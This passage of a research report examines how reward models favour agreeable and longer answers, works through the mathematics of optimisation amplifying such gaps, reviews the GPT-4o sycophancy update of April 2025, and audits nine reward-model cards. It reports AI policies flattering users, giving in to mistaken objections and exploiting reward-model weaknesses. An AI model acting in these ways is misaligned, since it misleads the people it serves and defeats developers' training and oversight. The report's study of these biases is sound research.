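The effect is small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. But the gap between the paired rubrics appeared for all 20 values the team had searched out, and it grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

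### How optimisation amplifies a gap in the scores

Shapira and colleagues explain this growth mathematically. They start from the exact solution given earlier, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(βr), for score r and optimisation strength β. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer. For agreement, g is 1 if the answer endorses the user's error and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem gives the change in the average of g for one prompt:

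change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over answers from the reference policy, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same answers. The feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr), whatever the reason for the correlation. For example, if agreeing answers score well only because they are more cheerful, training still produces more agreement.

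For a yes-or-no feature, the formula becomes

change in probability = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the reference policy's probability of agreeing, M₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, and M₀ is the average among correcting ones.

Suppose the reference policy endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 and every correction 0. At β = 1, M₁ is 2.718 and M₀ is 1, so Z is 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.515. The probability of agreeing rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.718 / 1.515 = 0.24, from 0.30 to 0.54. At β = 2 it reaches 0.76 because the developer has optimised harder, even though the reward model is no more biased.

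Because of the factor p(1 − p), a biased reward model causes a smaller increase when the starting policy rarely endorses the mistake. If the policy endorses it only 1% of the time, the same reward raises that to 2.7% at β = 1 and 6.9% at β = 2.

When β is small, the formula simplifies further:

change in probability ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of corrections)

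The last factor is the mean reward gap, which a developer can estimate by scoring some answers of each kind. Under weak optimisation, the sign of the gap alone determines whether agreement becomes more or less common.

Under stronger optimisation, average scores can be a poor guide to what the policy will favour, because e^(βr) gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent, score 5. Corrections then average 0.5, which is lower than the average for agreement. If 30% of answers agree before optimisation, 31% agree at β = 0.1 but only 7% at β = 1, because the excellent corrections then carry most of the weight. With the roles reversed, a few very persuasive agreeing answers could make a policy sycophantic even though corrections score higher on average. A test of a reward model should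 therefore compare the top scores in each group as well as the averages.

The result applies to length because g can be any feature. With weak optimisation, the average length changes by about the product of β, the within-prompt correlation between length and score, and their two standard deviations. If those standard deviations are 100 tokens and 1 point, then at β = 0.1 the correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT would add about 7 tokens, and the 0.134 that Fein and colleagues found for Skywork-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval would add about 1.

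Best-of-N has a formula of its own:

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Because only this ranking matters, a lead of 0.01 points has the same effect as a lead of 1 point. In the worked case, where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, best-of-N returns a correction only if all N draws are corrections. The probability of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 0.51 for two draws, 0.76 for four, and above 0.99 for 16.

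### Which labels create the gap

Shapira and colleagues then ask what the labels must look like for the reward model to favour agreement. Only pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction can directly show which kind people prefer. For each such pair, let P be the probability that annotators choose the agreeing answer. Their statistic is the average of the log-odds over these mixed pairs:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

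If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals the mean reward gap. The 1-point gap in the worked case would then mean annotators chose the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

Agreement can win most comparisons even when corrections get the higher average score. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 65% of the time, and the other 20% are so bad that they win only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of mixed pairs overall, but B is about −0.09 because the few large losses outweigh the many narrow wins. This limits what we can infer from tallies like those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, because they record which answer was more agreeable but not how decisively it would have won.

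Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which B is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that the gap must be positive if B is large enough:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 5 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.56 for the guarantee to apply. At that threshold, annotators choose agreement about 64% of the time, a much stronger preference than most of those measured.

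B concerns agreement with the user's view, whatever it is, so it can be positive both for a prompt that favours a policy and for one that opposes it. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Annotators may prefer answers that agree with an error because they like a supportive tone or because they hold the same mistaken belief. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worst when people judge answers to their own prompts, since the person who wrote the misconception also rates the correction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than data from independent annotators, but they don't test this. For invalid moral claims, the gap was largest in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, which loosely fits the conjecture. But across all claims, HH-RLHF had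 a larger gap than Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

### Testing the prediction on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either added a tentative guess or objected to the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three small public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The rate was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user objected than when the user guessed.

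On the other 60–70% of prompts, corrections scored higher, so optimisation should make the policy more accurate there. The 30–40% figure is also an uncertain measure of agreement bias, because the two instructions may have produced answers that differ in warmth or confidence, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no factual error, such as a published example in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

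To test whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on fresh answers from a different policy. The share of sycophantic answers rose with N where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. Some relationship was almost inevitable, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and choose the answers, but it is useful that a gap measured on answers written to order also predicted the direction of change in answers another policy wrote freely. A version of that policy trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original, though this is only one comparison.

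The best-of-N formula is exact apart from ties, but the results about training rest on assumptions that real training doesn't fully meet. They all assume that training reaches the exact optimum, and the link from labels to scores also assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any preferences. The theory also treats every prompt separately, whereas what a real policy learns on one prompt can change its responses to others, as may have happened with Claude 2.

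Training in several rounds can amplify these biases further. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists to label pairs of a policy's answers, and then trained the policy on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without reinforcement learning. Three rounds of DPO, with new answers from the updated policy each time, produced much more bold text and many more lists than one round with the same total number of prompts. After the first round, which used a third of the prompts, the policy already used these formats about as often as the policy trained on all the prompts at once. Reinforcement learning also amplified the planted preferences more than a single round of DPO did.

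In the worked case, one reason may be that Zhang and colleagues reset the reference policy after each round, so the penalty for moving away from it started again from zero. In the idealised formula, two rounds at β = 1 with a reset between them raise agreement from 0.30 to 0.54 and then to 0.76, the same result as one round at β = 2. A developer who reports only the penalty used in each round would make the optimisation look milder than it was.

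### How much of the behaviour was there before?

Several studies of open models have looked for the origin of the biases that training amplifies. Yang and colleagues tested versions of three models saved after pretraining on general text, after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and after preference training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the versions from before preference training already scored at least 92% as high as the versions from after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it level in the other five. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for the model OLMo 3 on opinion questions, came in a final stage whose rewards a program could check.

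This is good evidence that preference data is not the only source of sycophancy, but it is less informative about reward models. All three models were preference-trained with DPO or a close variant, so no reward model scored the policy's answers in a reinforcement learning loop. Yang and colleagues point out that other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had also been preference-trained, so some of the sycophancy could have come indirectly from earlier human feedback.

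The answer also depends on which behaviour a study measures. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages. A claim about the answer in the prompt influenced even models fresh from pretraining, and influenced them more when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. But abandoning an answer because the user objected was largely absent after pretraining and present in every later version. Yao and colleagues add that the usual measure, how often an answer changes, does not separate how strongly the claim influences the model from how firmly the model held its original answer. Later training makes models hold their answers more firmly, so a model can change its answers less often even when the user's claim influences it just as much.

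Preference training can also make a model give in to pressure more often, even when no individual label seems to reward giving in. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points for the same model at the same stage, but their test used escalating objections, and the model already gave in 60.5% of the time before DPO.

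Blank and colleagues found no examples in the preference data of an assistant giving in to a mistaken user. But in half of the data, one large model had generated all the preferred answers and one small model all the rejected ones, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Tülu 3, whose preferred answers came from a mixture of models, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO.

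A developer could read every pair in such a dataset and find nothing wrong. It is unclear whether a separate reward model would learn the same hidden signal, but the possibility is a good reason to record which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

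OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, is more specific and more careful. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

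In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes and named user feedback as a probable contributor. The common claim that thumbs-up data made GPT-4o sycophantic is still an inference, because neither account reports what happened when the company trained the model without the new signal, or gives figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after the update.

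The theory makes this explanation plausible, because when a developer adds up several rewards, their mean gaps add up too, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the primary reward puts corrections 1 point ahead and the ratings put agreement 1 point ahead. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, corrections lead by 0.6. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, agreement leads by 0.2 and optimisation starts to favour it, although neither reward has changed. These numbers are invented, since the company has not published its weights. The ratings also come from people judging answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophantic rewards.

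Testing before the launch did not stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures for such trials, and the new reward signal was based on the same kind of rating. If people gave more thumbs-up to answers that agreed with them, the resulting sycophancy would have looked like an improvement in the trial.

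## What do published reward-model cards say about known biases?

Developers disclose very little about length or agreement bias in their reward-model cards. The main pages of nine cards from NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Skywork and OpenAssistant include no test that changes an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and no test in which the user is mistaken. Some contain useful clues, and one gives benchmark scores that readers can use to calculate a rough measure of bias toward elaborate answers.

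### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a model card, a record of one or two pages, with each trained model. It responded to failures in commercial systems that came to light only after release, such as face recognition that worked badly for darker-skinned women. A card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

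The "factors" are conditions that may affect the model's performance, and the quantitative analyses give a separate result for each one. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to crash testing, where engineers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of factors. Its example is a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but the women it hired as secretaries were white.

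Most of the factors in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" concern people, but the framework is meant for any trained model, and one of its sample warnings is about length: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". For a reward model, the relevant conditions include whether the better answer is the longer one and whether the user has suggested a wrong answer. Combinations of conditions matter too, since a wrong suggestion misled Skywork-Llama-8B far more often in mathematics than on factual questions.

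The analogy with demographic groups is limited because a face-recognition system should work equally well for everyone, but a reward model needn't give long and short answers equal scores. A length result therefore also needs a baseline.

When a developer cannot publish its training data, Mitchell and colleagues still ask for minimal information, such as how the data is distributed across the relevant factors. Reporting the share of preference pairs in which the longer answer won would meet that request without revealing any text.

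### Nine cards compared

The three NVIDIA cards cover different reward-model designs. *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* (2024) describes a conventional model that gives a single score. *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* describes a model that gives five scores, including one for verbosity. *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025) describes a generative model that judges answers by a principle the user supplies, such as correctness.

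Ai2's cards are *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2 8B RM*, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM* and *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM*. Skywork has one card for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 and another for its V2 series from 2025. The oldest card is OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, which covers the DeBERTa model from the earlier tests. OpenAssistant last updated the card's text in February 2023.

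Developers can edit a card at any time, so the table gives the month of the version it describes.

| Card and version | Stated use | Preference data and labels | Evidence about length | Results for policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-70B (April 2025) | Predicting answer quality | HelpSteer2; people labelled it | None | Three benchmarks |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-4-340B (May 2026) | Synthetic data, training on AI feedback, judging | HelpSteer2; label source not stated | A verbosity score, but no bias test | None |
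| NVIDIA, Qwen3-GenRM (October 2025) | Scoring answers against a principle | HelpSteer3; people labelled it | RM-Bench results by difficulty | None |
| Ai2, Tulu V2 8B (September 2025) | Reinforcement learning; research | UltraFeedback; label source not stated | None | None |
| Ai2, Tülu 3 8B (February 2025) | Research and education | A mix of public, synthetic and human-created data; label source not stated | None | Many benchmarks, with no explanation of the reward model's role |
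| Ai2, OLMo 2 7B (July 2026) | Research and education | As for Tülu 3 | None | As for Tülu 3 |
| Skywork, 8B v0.2 (January 2025) | None specified | About 80,000 public pairs; reward models helped select them | None | None |
| Skywork, V2 series (January 2026) | General use; one variant for research only | 26 million pairs; people and language models curated them | Overall RM-Bench score only | None |
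| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (April 2026) | Judging answers, RLHF, detecting toxic answers | Four datasets, mostly human feedback | None | None |

None of the main pages includes a result for agreement with the user. Only the 70B and Qwen3 cards explain what a score means in terms of answers to the same prompt. In the 70B card, NVIDIA explicitly warns against comparing scores across prompts. Skywork gives no such warning, although its models' scores have the same limitation.

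### Forms written for chatbots

Several cards have a section on bias or limitations, but the text often describes a chatbot rather than a reward model. NVIDIA attaches standard forms called subcards to its models. The bias subcard in *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* (2024), a second page for the 70B model, has one field for how people from adversely affected groups took part in design and testing, and another for what the developers did to reduce unwanted bias. NVIDIA entered "None" in both.

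That answer isn't a finding that the model has no bias, and it may not reflect much thought about this particular model. NVIDIA's *Llama-3_1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1 / BIAS.md*, which accompanies a general-purpose language model, has the same two fields with the same answers.

The 70B model's explainability form suits a reward model even less. Under "Potential Known Risks", NVIDIA warns that the model may produce toxic text, but this model outputs a single number. The relevant risk is that it might score a toxic or false answer highly. Under "Performance Metrics", the form lists only throughput and latency, which measure speed. The limitations section of NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, in the company's software catalogue, also warns about toxic and inaccurate generated text.

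In its reward-model cards for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, Ai2 warns that the model "can produce problematic outputs". The performance tables cover assistants, and neither card includes the reward model's own accuracy on any test. In the Tülu 3 card, Ai2 labels the assistants' training stages as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. None of those stages obviously needs a learned reward model, so the table may contain no information about this one.

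The sample code on the OLMo 2 page treats the reward model as a chatbot, sending it the prompt "Who are you?" and requesting a reply of up to 40 tokens. Ai2's older Tulu V2 card is better in that it includes the reward model's own RewardBench scores, but its "Intended uses & limitations" section lists no limitations.

A later version of NVIDIA's form would suit reward models better. *STEM_Code / bias.md*, a third party's copy of that version for a Nemotron 3 Nano base model, has new fields for a bias metric, the characteristic with the largest difference in performance, and the feature with the worst performance. A developer could enter length and agreement results there without changing the form. NVIDIA entered "Not Relevant" for the base model's bias metric.

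### Clues in the data and the scoring formula

OpenAssistant reports the accuracy of its DeBERTa model on four datasets: 61.57% on WebGPT, 71.47% on summaries, 69.25% on Anthropic's data and 99.88% on a synthetic set. In the most candid statement about shortcuts in the nine cards, OpenAssistant says the synthetic pairs probably contain a surface pattern that makes the better answer trivial to identify.

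OpenAssistant doesn't identify the pattern, so it may have nothing to do with length, but the warning was a good reason to test the model for shortcuts. Three years later, the length test by Fein and colleagues showed that the model relied heavily on length in mathematics. Its accuracy on WebGPT was another clue, because it is almost the same as that of Singhal and colleagues' reward model, which had apparently learned little from that dataset except length.

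NVIDIA's 70B card reports that the model scored 85.7% on RewardBench's "Chat-Hard" category, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 91.4%. NVIDIA separated the questions by whether people or GPT-4 had decided the right answers. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the questions people had decided, but NVIDIA's model was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those GPT-4 had decided.

NVIDIA suggests that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences from OffsetBias, a dataset with GPT-4 labels. NVIDIA has an interest in this explanation and didn't test it by retraining either model. Still, the split is the kind of separate reporting Mitchell and colleagues wanted, and it matters for length bias because GPT-4o's choices differ from people's especially on length.

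Skywork's card for the v0.2 model lists OffsetBias among its sources but doesn't identify who labelled it. The card is otherwise unusually open about data. It names every source and describes how another reward model's scores helped choose which pairs to keep. Skywork also removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, and published the removed pairs.

These details also matter to other developers. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*, for a reward model released with RewardBench 2, lists Skywork's v0.2 dataset as training data. Any preference that OffsetBias picked up from GPT-4 could therefore reach a third developer's model.

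The 340B card has the only explicit adjustment for length. The model scores each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, typically from 0 to 4. For users who want a single number, NVIDIA recommends

score = 0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

The catalogue page defines verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, which is more sensible than a word count. But verbosity's negative weight doesn't guarantee that padding lowers the total. If extra text raises both verbosity and complexity by one point, the total goes up by 0.14. The card doesn't explain the weights or report a test of the combined score on padded answers.

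### What the benchmark scores reveal

The Qwen3 card comes closest to reporting a length result, with RM-Bench scores for five generative reward models, split into easy, normal and hard. NVIDIA doesn't explain that "hard" means the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a reader could easily take it to mean difficult questions. Subtracting the hard score from the easy one gives a rough measure of bias toward elaborate answers.

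| Reward model | Overall | Easy | Hard | Easy minus hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything-8B | 83.1% | 85.6% | 81.5% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM | 86.2% | 88.9% | 83.4% | 5.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B | 83.9% | 89.5% | 76.7% | 12.8 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 84.9% | 91.4% | 77.1% | 14.3 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | 82.7% | 91.2% | 71.2% | 20.0 |

The first and last models have almost the same overall score, but the last model's gap is about five times as large. Part of each gap may come from formatting rather than length.

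Skywork reports only overall RM-Bench scores for its V2 series, each the average of the easy, normal and hard scores. The best-known model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 92.8% overall. Even if its easy and normal scores were perfect, its hard score would be at least 78.4%, which rules out a hard score as low as the 46.6% of Skywork's 2024 model. The missing breakdown matters much more for the smallest V2 model, which scores 74.4% overall, so its hard score could be as low as 23.2%.

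RM-Bench doesn't measure agreement, so even a strong result doesn't rule out a bias toward it. Fein and colleagues published the agreement results for Skywork's models in March 2026, so Skywork couldn't have cited them in January. But researchers had been testing reward models for both biases since 2023, so Skywork could have run a similar test itself.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. On RewardBench 2, Skywork reports 84.1% for the 8B Llama model, 78.2% for the 8B Qwen model and 61.3% for the smallest model. Fein and colleagues report 89.4%, 85.4% and 69.8% for the same models. Both sources rank the models in the same order, but their scores differ by 5 to 9 points, enough to mislead anyone who compares a score from one source with a score from the other.

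### What happens after training

The 70B card is the only one of the nine that clearly reports how training with the reward model affected a policy. NVIDIA used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, and reports that the trained model scored 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2, 85.0 on Arena Hard and 8.98 on MT-Bench. NVIDIA describes all three benchmarks as predictors of how models rank in people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They therefore measure much the same thing as the reward model, and might miss other ways in which training made the policy worse.

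Ai2's Tülu 3 card includes a wider comparison. Its tables list "Nemotron Llama 3.1 70B", apparently the policy NVIDIA trained, next to the model NVIDIA started from.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Nemotron Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 33.4 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.7 | 84.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 73.8 | 0.7 |

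The policy scored much higher on the preference benchmark and lower on the others. A reasoning score of 0.7 almost certainly means that the scoring program couldn't read the answers, and the same problem may explain some of the drop in mathematics. The table shows how much the choice of benchmarks can leave out, but it doesn't show that length or agreement bias caused any of these changes. Ai2 also reports an AlpacaEval score of 66.1 for what seems to be the same policy that NVIDIA scored at 57.6.

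AlpacaEval's length-controlled score adjusts for the advantage that longer answers have with its judge. This makes comparisons between assistants fairer, but it also means a policy could write much longer answers without this showing in the score. The 70B card doesn't give the average answer length before and after training.

NVIDIA's technical reports contain some of this missing information. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the policy's responses could lengthen rapidly during RLHF. It distinguishes this from exploitation of the reward model, because most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning and the reward model received only the final answer. NVIDIA then adjusted the reward to favour shorter responses, comparing each one only with others to the same prompt so that hard problems weren't penalised for needing more words. It gave bonuses for brevity only to high-quality answers.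 Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

A card that reported only the growth in total length, including reasoning, could suggest a length bias where there was none. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), both the reasoning and the final answers grew longer. This is consistent with a length bias in the reward model, but training combined its scores with many other rewards, so the cause is uncertain. NVIDIA raised the length penalties attached to the reward model's scores and found that alternately tightening and loosening them improved accuracy while keeping answers shorter.

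NVIDIA gives the most candid warning in its 2026 technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, writing that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Generative reward models that reason before judging reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain", so NVIDIA built a much larger one, with 550 billion parameters.

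The card for that model, which NVIDIA (2026) released in June, identifies the policy the model helped to train and explains its scoring scales. For training details, it refers readers to the technical report, which contains the warning. Like the Qwen3 model, this model can judge answers by principles the user supplies. This complicates any bias result, because a reward model might favour long answers when judging general helpfulness but penalise them when judging concision.

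Developers of closed models usually don't publish reward-model cards. OpenAI described the change to GPT-4o's rewards only after it began withdrawing the sycophantic update.

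## What should a reward-model card state about length and agreement?

A reward-model card should let a developer predict which bad answers the model will score too highly, how often, and what may happen to a policy trained on those scores. Scoring a few tens of thousands of answers is enough to provide most of this information. Measuring the effect on a policy takes more work, but no benchmark score can replace it.

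Published recommendations each cover part of what a reward-model card needs. Mitchell and colleagues wrote their template for any trained model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) proposes a 100-point scale for rating AI model documentation. The scale gives sycophancy 2 points and has no entry for length. Lamparth and colleagues give the most relevant advice, but they address it to researchers who publish bias corrections and to benchmark developers, so applying it to model cards goes beyond their paper.

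The table combines these recommendations with fields proposed in this report, which are marked "new". The report also proposes dividing cards into minimum and full versions. A minimum card requires only preference data and scoring runs, while a full card also requires human judges and some policy training.

| Field | What the developer should state | Basis | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Exact model name, release date, changes since the last version | Mitchell and colleagues | Minimum |
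| Scoring settings | Input format and software used to compute the scores | New | Minimum |
| Uses | Intended uses and unsuitable ones | Mitchell and colleagues | Minimum |
| Preference data | Who or what chose the labels, and which models wrote the answers | Mitchell and colleagues for training data in general; these details are new | Minimum |
| Length gap in the data | Average length of chosen and rejected answers, and how often the longer one won | New | Minimum |
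| Length bias | Definition, test set, statistic, direction and interval | Mitchell and colleagues for the structure; the choice of test is new | Minimum |
| Agreement bias | The same, with regressive and progressive rates | As for length | Minimum |
| Human baseline | How often people prefer the longer or more agreeable version | New | Full |
| Biases not tested | Every bias that plausibly matters and has no result | Mitchell and colleagues | Minimum |
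| Fixes | What the developer changed, and the effect on the targeted bias and on others | Lamparth and colleagues | Scores in the minimum card, policies in the full one |
| Spread of scores | Standard deviation on a fixed set of answers, before and after any fix | Lamparth and colleagues | Minimum |
| Results from policies | Changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, for at least two reference policies of different lineage | Lamparth and colleagues | Full |

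Developers should also agree on names for the fields. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in 100 model cards on Hugging Face, including 97 for usage information. They recommend publishing a machine-readable copy of each card with fixed field names, so that a program can compare many models.

### Version, uses and data

A card can become wrong when the model changes. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a sample card that shows results for two versions of a classifier that rates how toxic a comment is. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. For reward models, the scoring settings also matter, since Skywork's RewardBench 2 scores differ by 5 to 9 points from those Fein and colleagues obtained for the same models.

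Mitchell and colleagues compare the list of unsuitable uses to the warning labels on food and toys. For most reward models, this list should include comparing scores across prompts and applying one cut-off score to all prompts, because each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant. It should also include fact-checking if the user's opinion can change which answer scores higher. A developer who has tested agreement only on factual questions should warn that the results don't cover flattery.

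The source of the labels affects both the bias and attempts to correct it. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a length correction fitted to a language model's judgements may affect sycophancy differently from one fitted to people's, because length and agreement may be linked differently in the two sets of labels.

There are two reasons to name the models that wrote the answers. First, Blank and colleagues found that a policy can pick up sycophancy from the contrast between two models' answers even when no single pair looks sycophantic. Second, Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of one language model's writing compared with that of nine others, and found that Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correlated at +0.25 with resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and at −0.21 with resemblance to the older Llama-2-7B. These correlations are weak, and some of the difference may arise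 because the newer model writes better answers, but a developer about to train a Qwen policy would want to know about them.

The length gap takes minutes to compute, and publishing it reveals none of the text. The finished model still needs testing, because a reward model can amplify a small length gap in its labels, as the one trained on WebGPT did.

### What to write about each bias

The usual warning is something like "This model may favour longer answers." Mamirov and colleagues would class it as "mentioned only", their label for an entry that is present but superficial. It doesn't tell a developer how large the effect is or where it occurs. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, results from Fein and colleagues support a much more useful statement:

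> On grade-school math, this model ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one 75.2% of the time when the correct solution is concise (171 words on average) and 67.7% of the time when it is padded (477 words). Among answers to the same general request, longer answers tend to score slightly higher (correlation 0.13).

A developer who read the vague version might subtract a length penalty from every score. On mathematics, that penalty would strengthen the model's existing bias against padded correct solutions.

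A definition matters most for agreement, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. The developer should name the behaviour tested and avoid the word "sycophancy" where possible.

The description of the test set should include the instructions used to make the pairs. Fein and colleagues told a language model to make the solution at least two to three times as long by adding explanation, detail and context, while keeping the same answer. With different instructions, the model might have added useful content or obvious filler, and the result might have been different.

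Developers should also break results down by type of question. Wrong suggestions misled Skywork-Llama-8B far more often in mathematics than on PlausibleQA, so a developer could raise or lower the overall rate by changing the mix of questions. Results for smaller groups are less certain, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues want confidence intervals, along with the method used to calculate them.

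A human baseline is essential when the question has no right answer, but not when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. The minimum card therefore relies on mathematics and factual questions, which let a developer find clear errors without paying anyone to judge answers.

If a developer has not tested for length or agreement bias, the card should say "Not tested". An empty field, or the "None" that NVIDIA entered in its bias form, could also mean that tests found no bias. This recommendation is in line with Mitchell and colleagues, who ask developers to list the factors likely to affect performance separately from those they evaluated, and to explain any difference.

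### Fixes and the spread of scores

If a developer has corrected a bias, the card should show what else changed. Correcting one bias can push a policy towards exploiting another feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published studies of corrections they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that policies improved but did not include the measurements of other features that would reveal a side effect.

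Even with such measurements, a developer can claim only no substitution among the features it measured. A correction could shift a policy towards refusals or heavy formatting, and a test of length, confidence and sycophancy would not detect this.

Lamparth and colleagues also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores on the same set of answers before and after a fix. Halving every score leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it scores, so halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

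A correction tested by Fein and colleagues shows that this can happen. They reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's sensitivity to the order in which a prompt lists possible answers. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 85.4% to 85.3%, but the average lead of right answers over wrong ones fell from 10.68 points to 6.94. If all the leads shrank in proportion, a policy trained on the corrected scores would in effect face a penalty about 1.5 times as strong. It might exploit the reward model less because the optimisation was weaker, and the developer could mistake this for a benefit of the correction.

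The spread also helps users choose the size of a length penalty. On the same benchmark, the AllenAI model's average lead was 2.81 points. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens would outweigh most of that model's leads, but Skywork-Qwen-8B's leads are larger and would often exceed the penalty.

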